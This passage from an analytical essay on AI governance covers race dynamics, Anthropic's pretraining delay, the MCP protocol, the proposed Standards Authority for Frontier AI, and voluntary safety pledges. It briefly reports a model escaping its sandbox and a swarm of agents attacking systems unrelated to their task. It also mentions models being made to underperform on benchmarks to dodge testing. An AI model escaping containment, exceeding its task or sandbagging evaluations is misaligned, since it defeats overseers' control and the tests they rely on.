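Tan proposes two remedies. One is liability large enough to cover both sides' losses. Nobody could collect after the worst disasters, but Tan argues that the threat of liability would deter reckless deployment beforehand. The other is to share the prize, so that coming second is bearable.

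The two models disagree mainly about what happens when one side waits. Tan assumes the race has already begun and the rival will go ahead regardless, so waiting doesn't avoid anything. Fudenberg and Koh allow a firm's restraint to change what its rival does. Tan also assumes that the loser gets almost nothing, which may be true of superintelligence but doesn't describe a market where several companies sell comparable AI systems. To choose between the models in a real case, one would want to know whether one developer's restraint has ever slowed another, and how much a developer loses by being second.

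### What the companies did in 2026

Two events in 2026 provided some evidence on both points. In July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

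Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, joined the call in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down, that AI was increasingly speeding up AI research and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. Anthropic would give outside evaluators much the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. A developer might behave roughly this way if it thought it faced an assurance problem, making its own conduct easier to check and leaving the most demanding steps to an agreement.

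Other leaders, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, voiced support. Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival companies at a staff meeting (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). But a company's wish for its rivals to slow down is weak evidence, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to slow down, and would keep racing if they did. A company that is ahead may also want a pause to preserve its lead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race is harmful, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it and objected to letting the industry police itself.

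Giving something up is better evidence. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people intend. No incident had forced the decision. Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

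The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. In its model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The postponement is short mainly because other research continues while the training run is on hold.

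Anthropic's other new commitment may matter more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait has a limited effect because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse.

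Amodei and Lifland could both be right, since a company may lose sales by releasing a model six weeks late even if its research barely slows. The delay counts against the most extreme version of the race argument, which holds that no leading company can risk any visible restraint, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would accept a large loss of position. Investors didn't seem alarmed. In *AI*, a newsletter post, Parekh (2026) relays a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Perhaps investors thought six weeks didn't matter, or that a reputation for safety was worth more than the lost time.

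In early December it was too soon to know how rivals would respond. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared safety standards on the same day, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. But *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) dates OpenAI's own training delay to September and links it to a security failure. If so, OpenAI was reacting to a danger of its own, and the delay is weak evidence of whether one company's restraint encourages another's.

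Competition can reward companies for being careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies became more interested in the practice after a few people had told them this. This is one chief executive's account of his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible, and it contradicts the assumption that being careful always puts a company behind. Amodei concedes that this approach works best for a leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the influence doesn't justify the speedup because Anthropic's own standard of safety is still far too low. He also worries that recruits may praise a practice just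 to show that they fit in.

### When talk creates the race

People who expect a race may bring one about. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that talk of a race is risky even if no race is under way, because it can encourage developers to cut corners and make cooperation harder. *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) argued that there was little good evidence that China was racing the United States to superintelligence, and that acting on the belief that it was could make it true.

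Fudenberg and Koh's results suggest when this should worry us. In the example above, racing and pacing are both equilibria at 7% danger, so anything that changes the firms' expectations can change the outcome. At 3%, the firms would race regardless of what anyone said. By the same reasoning, the 2026 calls for restraint have some value even where they aren't binding, provided that rivals believe them.

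Those who see a real race with China can point to how close the competitors are. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But the US may lose less ground by slowing down than this implies. Lifland and colleagues argue that slower American progress would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less to steal. If they are right, then unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the follower can't keep racing at full speed while the leader waits. Still, Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore probably require an agreement with China.

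### Telling a race from other problems

An investigator can look for several signs, none of them conclusive alone.

| What to look at | If rank is driving the problem | If something else is |
|---|---|---|
| How a developer divides its computing power | More goes to improving capabilities when a rival gets closer | The division doesn't depend on rivals |
| What happens after a rival verifiably slows down | Others slow down too, or hurry to get ahead | Their safety work stays the same |
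| Safety work that delays no launch, such as paying into a shared fund | Developers are willing to do it | They neglect this as well |
| What a reluctant developer asks for | A rule that also binds its rivals | Money, staff or a common format |

Better data on how companies use their computing power would help. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide it and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, 64% goes to capabilities research and 4% to other research, including safety. They roughly estimate that capping capabilities work at 15% from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year. An audited shift of that size would also be much stronger evidence of a company's willingness to give up its competitive position than a postponed training run is.

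The signs can mislead if developers are slowing down for unrelated reasons. Siddiqui reported, for example, that in September OpenAI was short of computing power and temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company in that position might postpone some work whether or not its rivals did.

Another check is to imagine that one company owned every frontier model. There would be no race between developers, but automated programs could still overload small websites, and inexperienced contributors could still exhaust the volunteers who maintain free software. Criminals could still misuse the models, and hospitals and governments would still have to agree on a common way to report failures. A race can make such problems worse, but it doesn't create them.

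This check can't distinguish a race from free-riding among developers, because a single owner would end both. A better test for that is to imagine that the developers stay separate but split all their profits equally, whoever is ahead. If each would still leave the safety research to the others, they are free-riding.

A single owner might not be more cautious than two rivals. Suppose the worked example had only one firm, and its profits still grew by about 20% a year when it raced. It would keep to the safety threshold only if the danger above that threshold exceeded about 10% a year, whereas two firms could sustain pacing once the danger reached about 5%. Two rivals have less to lose by slowing down together, because part of what each gains from speed comes out of the other's profits. A real monopolist might have less reason to hurry than this assumes, since no competitor could take its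 customers, but it would still weigh its own profits against a disaster that mostly harmed other people.

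## How to get rival developers onto one standard

A compatibility standard, such as a common plug, lets products work together. A safety standard limits harm by requiring burdensome work, such as a month of tests before a release. Firms usually want to adopt a compatibility standard once most others have, but they may be happy to ignore a safety standard that most others follow. Mueller (2026) describes standards as the dominant way of governing digital technologies, from the internet to mobile networks. But firms that build networks want their products to connect, so the success of standards there may not carry over to rules that firms would rather avoid.

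### Network effects and tipping

Suppose ten firms each choose between two protocols, which are sets of rules that let programs exchange information. Five firms prefer protocol A and five prefer B. A firm gains 1 point for every other firm on its protocol and 3 points for using its favourite. If they all use their favourites, each shares a protocol with four others and gets 7 points. A firm that switched alone would join five others but give up its favourite, so it would get only 5. So no firm switches, even though a single protocol would give 12 points to the firms that prefer it and 9 to the rest.

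Economists call the gain from each additional user a network effect, and it can create a tipping point. Once seven firms use A, each of the remaining three gets 5 by staying with B and 7 by switching. Each firm that switches makes B less useful to those that stay. An organiser who starts from an even split therefore needs to persuade only two firms to switch. Those two get 6 instead of 7 until the others follow, so a temporary payment of just over 1 to each could be enough.

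The same effect can trap firms on a bad protocol. If all ten use A and someone invents a better one, a firm that moves alone loses all nine of its connections. The new protocol would have to be worth more than 9 to attract even a firm that never liked A.

Firms can also support both protocols. In the even split, this is worthwhile for a firm if it costs less than 5. But if the five firms that prefer B all support both, the five that prefer A can reach everyone without supporting B, so each side has a reason to wait for the other.

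### How AI agents came to share a protocol

AI agents need a way to connect to the tools they use, such as calendars and databases. Linking 10 AI applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate connectors. With a shared protocol, each application and each tool needs only one, for a total of 110.

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024. OpenAI announced support for it in March 2025 and Google in April. That December, Anthropic handed it to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts shared software projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund with Anthropic, and its supporters included Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic then counted more than 10,000 active public MCP servers, which are programs that make a tool or data source available through the protocol. It also reported over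 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. Downloads overstate use because automated systems fetch the same software repeatedly. The support of Anthropic's main rivals is better evidence that the industry had converged.

When MCP moved to the foundation, the governing board took charge of budgets, new members and new projects, but each project kept control of its own technical direction. MCP's rules reserved no seats for companies. People took part as individuals and could propose changes to the specification, although the lead maintainers kept a veto.

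The rivals gave up fairly little. Anthropic handed over ownership of MCP, which it might have used to tie customers to its products. OpenAI accepted a competitor's design and contributed AGENTS.md, its format for giving instructions to coding agents. No one had to delay a model or let outsiders inspect their safety work. OpenAI and Google adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it, so neutral ownership can't explain the initial adoption, though it probably made firms more willing to keep relying on the protocol.

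A compatibility standard can sometimes enforce safety rules too, since, as Mueller points out, standards can build constraints into a technology. Suppose the shared protocol rejected any agent that skipped a permission check. A firm in the example would lose 9 by being cut off and gain only what it saved by skipping the check. But this works only for things that other systems can detect when they connect. They can't detect, for example, whether a developer has tested its model for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon.

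### When obeying costs something

Now suppose the same ten firms consider a safety standard that costs each firm 4 to obey. Each firm that obeys makes a damaging accident less likely, which is worth 1 to every firm, including itself. The table compares one firm's choices under the two kinds of standard. In the compatibility columns, the firm prefers the other protocol.

| Other firms already on the standard | Compatibility: join | Compatibility: stay out | Safety: obey | Safety: ignore |
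|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5** | 5 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| **6** | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| **7** | 7 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| **9** | 9 | 3 | 6 | 9 |

A firm gains 3 by ignoring the safety standard no matter how many others follow it, so recruiting a few leaders won't bring in the rest. A firm will comply only if the penalty for cheating, multiplied by the chance of being caught, exceeds 3.

A smaller group can sometimes keep to a standard without penalties. If only three firms obey, each of them loses 1. If five obey, each gains 1 while the outsiders get 5. Those five might stick to the standard if they agreed to abandon it as soon as anyone left, because a deserter would then gain nothing. But the ten firms would gain only 30 in total, compared with 60 if all of them obeyed. A few companies may also volunteer for a costly standard because they have more to lose from an accident, or because they hope to win customers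 or influence a future law.

### The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published in July 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called for an American body to test the most capable models. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers at the industry's expense. Developers would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

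Hassabis wants industry to provide most of the funding because the body would need leading experts and a lot of computing power. He also wants the body to update its tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, which would be hard to do through legislation. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The Trump administration was considering a similar watchdog, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised the president against the idea (Gold, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, 2026), and a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic then continued on their own, and in September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic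 AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a standards body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese news article by 李, has the fullest list of SAFA's planned functions. SAFA would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety and security incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments. According to the article, the White House had told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. If that is right, the companies are doing what the government asked, and SAFA might later become the basis of something official.

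Without the government, though, SAFA would lack much of what makes FINRA effective. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises FINRA. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. Cohere competes with the body's founders, so both sides have an interest in the outcome. Hassabis writes that being designated a "Frontier Lab" would carry significant prestige. A business customer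 might well read that label as a mark of quality, even though smaller developers would lack it because they were exempt from the tests, not because they had failed them.

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, objects instead that predictions of AI destroying humanity have no scientific basis. If he is right, developers would be working to prevent a disaster that was never likely. But they would still have reason to test for more ordinary dangers, such as AI models helping people carry out cyberattacks.

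Anyone building a standards body has to decide its scope and membership, then write the rules, test models, certify the results and enforce the rules, and each step can fail in a different way.

### Scope

Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, regardless of where it was developed or whether people can download it. The body would update the thresholds as AI improved. Other models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

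If the thresholds for testing rise with the best models, a model that needed testing last year may be exempt this year, though it is no less dangerous. But thresholds that never rise will eventually cover half the industry. It would be safer to base them on specific abilities, such as finding serious software flaws without help, and to raise them only when defences have improved. If the thresholds use benchmarks, a developer can also avoid testing by making its model score lower than it could.

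A review before release also misses models that a developer uses only internally. In November 2026 the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of controls on internal use and training among the gaps in regulation (*Guardrails for growth*).

### Membership

SAFA's founders haven't settled how a company would become a member. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to join the first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. An accident could come from one of the missing developers, so starting with the three leaders may not be enough for a safety standard, though it might be for a compatibility standard.

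Holding every developer to one standard can also burden small companies more than large ones. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of annual revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but 20% at one that earns $10 million. Fees could instead be proportional to revenue, or a common fund could pay for small developers' tests.

Hassabis expects companies to help fix critical faults found after release. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can fix it for all its users, but the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't recall copies people have already downloaded. Requiring such fixes would amount to a ban on open weights, while exempting open models entirely would leave the most permanent releases unchecked. A reasonable compromise is stricter testing before an open release in exchange for fewer duties afterwards. Open-weight developers need a say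 in that trade-off, and Hassabis would give them representatives on the board.

### Drafting

Drafters can start from the safety frameworks that leading developers already publish. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares these frameworks with international risk management standards. But a common standard that starts from them may only describe what its founding developers already do. To check for this, drafters can ask each founding developer what it would have to change when the standard took effect. If none can name anything, the standard won't improve their conduct, though it may still improve that of other companies.

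Requiring unanimity also tends to produce weak rules. Suppose a basic set of tests costs each of ten firms 4 and prevents harm worth 6 to each, so each gains 2. A thorough set prevents harm worth 12 to each firm and costs nine of them 7, so those nine would each gain 5. But the tenth firm has older systems and would have to spend 13, so it vetoes the thorough tests. The other nine would have gained 27 more in total than under the basic tests, and they could have won the tenth firm's vote by paying it just over 3. A majority vote would also have produced the stricter rule, but the tenth firm might then have quit.

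ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes that a regulator set the standards, with advice from industry, government analysts and independent researchers. Standards could never fall below a level already set, which would stop companies from lobbying for weaker rules when competition got tougher. The same rule could also make a useless test hard to remove, unless the regulator could replace it with a better one.

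The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that AI companies should not fund the work of defining what counts as safe. Companies could fund shared testing equipment instead. This division looks sensible because equipment needs more money and gives its funders less opportunity to bend the rules. But someone else would have to pay the people who draft the standard, and no government has committed to doing so.

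Drafting a standard can go wrong even with a law behind it, as it has in Europe. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that follows an official "harmonised standard" is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company that complies in another way has to show that its method is good enough. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards organisations to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. With the standards still unfinished, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone those duties, in some cases until December 2027.

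If a legal duty takes effect only once a standard is finished, a company that dislikes the duty can benefit from slow drafting without arguing against it. Roberts and Ziosi (2025), in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, argue that traditional standards bodies are better suited to settled questions than to the frontier, where researchers still disagree about what to measure. The law could name a fallback, such as a regulator's interim rules, that takes effect if the drafters are late, so that delay would no longer postpone the duty.

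### Testing

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already tests some frontier models. 李 reports that some members of SAFA's working group doubt CAISI has the resources to keep up and want to add their own tests. The group hasn't decided whether SAFA should test models directly or how it would divide the work with CAISI. OpenAI's June blueprint for federal law called for a stronger CAISI instead, according to a commentary by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

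Some overlap between the two testing bodies would be useful. If each misses a dangerous ability 20% of the time and their methods are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. If they run the same tests, the second body adds almost nothing. The worst arrangement would be for each to assume that the other had covered a given area, such as biological risks.

A tester also needs guaranteed access to models. The Council on Foreign Relations article points out that companies currently grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. A tester that depends on a company's permission has a reason not to offend that company. The House of Commons committee also lists the lack of statutory powers to access models as a gap.

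Developers may also train a model to pass the tests rather than to be safe. Hassabis therefore wants the body to move from tests designed with developers to secret ones of its own. But secret tests make the body's security more important. A body with early access to every leading company's models would be a tempting target for spies, who could use its findings to learn which models are most useful for an attack.

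### Certification

A certificate lets people who weren't at the tests know that a developer met the standard, but it is useful only if someone would notice a false one. Customers can rarely spot one, because a model with a hidden dangerous ability may still answer everyday questions well.

The Illinois law SB 315, signed in July 2026, tackles this by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An annual audit is harder to avoid than a voluntary review, but its value depends on what the auditor checks. If the auditor only compares a company's conduct with its own promises, the company can pass by promising little. A shared standard would fix that, so the Illinois law and a body like SAFA could strengthen each other.

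They could also weaken each other. SAFA plans to accredit auditors, so the companies being audited might end up deciding who may audit them. A developer that pays its auditor can also look for a lenient one. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this to credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. To prevent this, the accrediting body could assign auditors at random and pay them from a common fund. It could also have a second team repeat a sample of audits without warning and publish how often the two teams disagreed.

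Certificates go out of date. A developer may retrain a certified model or give it new tools, and an annual audit could miss months of changes. The certificate should therefore name the version and setup the auditor examined, and expire when the developer makes a substantial change.

### Enforcement

In the ten-firm example, cheating was worth 3 to a firm. If the only penalty is losing a certificate worth 5, inspectors have to catch more than 60% of cheats to deter cheating. If there is also a fine of 25, they have to catch more than 10%. A voluntary body can withdraw certificates and publish failures, but it usually has no power to fine companies that can leave. Competition law also limits how rivals may punish one another.

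Large customers and insurers could make the certificate more valuable by insisting on it. A government could do the same by buying only certified models, or by protecting certified developers from some lawsuits over what users do with their models. Legal protection is riskier, because if the standard turns out to be weak, developers will have less reason to exceed it.

The leaders of the companies behind SAFA have disagreed about how much to compel developers. In July, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei favoured a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, that would have the power from its first day to block a model's release. Hassabis preferred to start with voluntary reviews and make them compulsory later. Starting with voluntary reviews gives testers time to find out which tests work. It also leaves a period in which a developer can ignore a bad result,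 and opponents of regulation may try to make that period permanent. A fixed date for making reviews compulsory would help, particularly if the government had to justify any postponement in public.

Amodei still supports legislation. His November essay proposes principles for new laws and presents Anthropic's voluntary measures as steps towards them. OpenAI's June blueprint would write state laws, including the Illinois one, into federal law and then stop the states from making their own. A single national rule would spare developers from having to meet different requirements in different states. But if Congress overrode the states first and left enforcement to an industry body without powers, developers would face less pressure than under the Illinois law alone. The federal audit requirement and its penalties should therefore take effect before the state ones lapse.

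## How to make ethics commitments hold

A company that refuses on principle to build a surveillance system loses the contract, but the whole AI industry shares some of the trust it earns. Suppose 20 companies could each make $10 million from such contracts, and each refusal raises public trust by an amount worth $1 million to every company. A company that refuses alone loses $9 million. If all 20 refuse, each gives up $10 million, gains $20 million from the added trust, and ends up $10 million ahead. These payoffs don't depend on how the companies rank against each other, so this is a summation problem and not a race. Real cases can be harder because a customer that one company turns away may find another supplier, and then the refusal earns the industry very little trust.

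The industry first responded by writing down principles. A 2019 survey by Jobin and colleagues found at least 84 documents setting out ethical principles for AI, 88% of them released since 2016. LaCroix and Mohseni (2021) cite this count in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* and are pessimistic about what the documents achieved. Many were too vague to guide anyone, and their authors often had an interest in steering policy towards their own priorities. A 2018 study by McNamara and colleagues found that ethical codes had almost no effect on how technology professionals behaved. Some critics proposed better principles, but LaCroix and Mohseni object that nothing would make people follow those either. They ask instead when following a principle would be in someone's own interest.

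### When following a norm pays

In their model, 100 researchers work in groups of up to 20, such as laboratories. Each starts with the same resources and either gives up a fixed amount to follow a proposed norm or ignores it. If enough of the group follow the norm, nobody is harmed. If too few do, there is some chance that everyone in the group, including those who followed the norm, loses part of what they have.

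A researcher's choice therefore affects the outcome only when the group is exactly one follower short. If following takes a fraction *c* of a researcher's resources, and a failure brings a chance *r* of losing a fraction *m* of them, then following is in the researcher's interest when the chance that their choice is decisive is greater than *c*/(*rm*).

Suppose each researcher has 100 and loses 10 by following an ethics commitment, which succeeds only if at least half the group follows it. If it fails, each researcher has a 50% chance of losing 80, an average loss of 40. Following is therefore better on average for a researcher whose choice has more than a 25% chance of deciding whether the commitment succeeds. The table covers the case where each of the others is equally likely to follow or not.

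| Group size | Followers needed | Chance that one researcher's choice is decisive | Average loss that following prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 100% | 40 |
| **4** | 2 | 37.5% | 15 |
| **6** | 3 | 31% | 12.5 |
| **20** | 10 | 18% | 7 |

Following the norm is worth its cost of 10 in every group except the largest. It would be worthwhile there too if the cost fell to 5, or if researchers believed they would lose 80 on average from a failure. People act on the risk they perceive, even if the actual risk is different.

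Researchers in the model learn by copying each other rather than by doing this arithmetic. From time to time, a researcher compares results with a randomly chosen colleague and tends to copy whoever is doing better. With the settings LaCroix and Mohseni use, a researcher copies a colleague who is ahead by a tenth of the starting resources only about 62% of the time. Researchers also occasionally change their behaviour at random, which represents experiments and mistakes. In small groups, followers are more often in groups that succeed, partly because their own choice helps the group succeed, so others see them doing well and copy them. In very large groups, followers and non-followers succeed about equally often, and non-followers keep the resources that following would have used.

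Even a group of four can fail, because a lone follower can't reach the threshold of two. Without random changes, the norm dies out when fewer than about 10% of researchers follow it. Above that share, it spreads until about 64% follow it, then stops because most groups already have enough followers without one more.

LaCroix and Mohseni concluded that organisers should keep the burden of complying low, work through small groups, and offer several modest agreements instead of one long package, since a researcher who can't accept one item in a package has to reject the whole package. They saw little reason to expect UNESCO's planned recommendation on AI ethics to work better than the 84 earlier documents, and suggested letting member states fill in the details. UNESCO's members adopted the recommendation in November 2021.

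### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that everyone who promises to follow the norm does so, but companies may not keep their pledges. It has no fines or rewards, and all its researchers are identical. LaCroix and Mohseni also recommend letting people choose whom they cooperate with, but groups in the model form at random, so this recommendation is based on other research.

The case for small groups also depends on the model's assumption that a group's failure hurts only that group. But when one AI company causes a scandal, the public may trust all of them less. If the harm falls on 20 companies, dividing them into five groups of four with separate agreements doesn't make any company's choice more decisive. Small groups should therefore work best where the harm stays local, as when a hospital laboratory mishandles its own patients' data.

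LaCroix and Mohseni suggest that overstating the danger may do less harm than understating it. But exaggerating seems unwise for anyone who will need to be believed when they issue another warning. Promptly publishing reports of real incidents would also raise the perceived risk, without damaging the organisers' credibility.

### Three pledges from late 2026

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees the other three layers.

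The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) does not list the United States, China, Google or Meta among the signatories. On 4 December the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published the Dumfries House Principles. Constantin's *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reports that the principles came out of a meeting King Charles held with AI leaders in September, and that Ditchley wrote them in confidential talks with the participants.

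| | Joint Commitment | Paris Call | Dumfries House Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Signatories** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI | Unclear; people from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI contributed |
| **Duties** | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents | Ten values, such as human accountability where the stakes are highest |
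| **Deadline** | 31 December 2026 for the team and the auditor; 31 January 2027 for minimum standards and a board review | None | None |
| **Checking** | An auditor that each company hires for itself | Outside testing, but no common limits on risk to test against | None |
| **Penalty** | None announced | None reported | None |

Reporters disagree about whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls the companies signatories in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, while Faisal (2026) writes in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* that there is no list of signatories. If a company later ignored the principles, it could say it had only attended the talks.

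The Joint Commitment is by far the most concrete of the three, but it had no dates until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) sets out the timetable. Each company must hire an auditor by the end of the year, but there is no deadline for finishing the audit, and the companies need only "aim" to hold the board meeting by 31 January. The steps are also in an awkward order, because auditors will arrive a month before the companies must have minimum standards in place. Each company sets its own standards, so it can pass by setting lax ones. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to work on common standards, and the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI might eventually supply some.

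LaCasse describes the new deadlines as binding but says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed one. Stan calls the pledges voluntary. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission when he listed the agencies that could deal with misuse of AI. The omission matters because the commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and breaking a public promise may count as deception.

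### Whether companies kept earlier pledges

The best evidence about such promises comes from the Biden administration's voluntary commitments of 2023. Sixteen companies eventually made them, the last being Apple in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). The eight commitments included outside testing of models before release and protection of model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model.

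In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI came first with 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

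A company with excellent security would also score zero if it published nothing about it, so those zeros don't prove that 11 companies left their models unguarded. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but the public can't distinguish a careful company that publishes nothing from a careless one. Neither gains any trust from the pledge, and the careful one gets nothing back for its spending. An auditor who inspected the security and published only a grade would help more than fuller disclosure.

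At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining how they would manage severe risks. Twenty companies eventually joined. Twelve had published frameworks by the time *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, which means much of the shortfall was in things that at least one competitor already did.

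Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence that companies did what they had promised, whereas Stelling, Murray and colleagues judged how good the promised documents were. A company could have kept its Seoul promise on time with a framework that scored 8%. Any pledge to produce a document can be kept with a poor one, including the Joint Commitment's promise to announce a "roadmap" for technical controls.

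### When conferences required impact statements

Research conferences can refuse to publish a paper, so some have tried requirements that are stronger than a pledge. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact on society, including harmful effects. But authors could write that the requirement didn't apply to their work, and the organisers said a poor statement alone wouldn't lead to rejection.

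Almost everyone could comply, since a paragraph takes little time, and by LaCroix and Mohseni's reasoning that should have helped. But the organisers asked for so little that a researcher could comply without thinking hard. The following year NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. For *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2022) collected the statements from all the 2020 papers. They concluded that such a requirement needs better incentives, clearer guidance and more open discussion of what authors write.

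The experiment had some value because it made thousands of researchers write about consequences they might otherwise have ignored, and it left a public record that others could study. Sharing the work while keeping the duty would be a better way to reduce the burden on researchers. For example, a conference could provide specialists to help with the few papers that carry serious risks and ask nothing of the rest.

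### Do weak pledges build norms or displace law?

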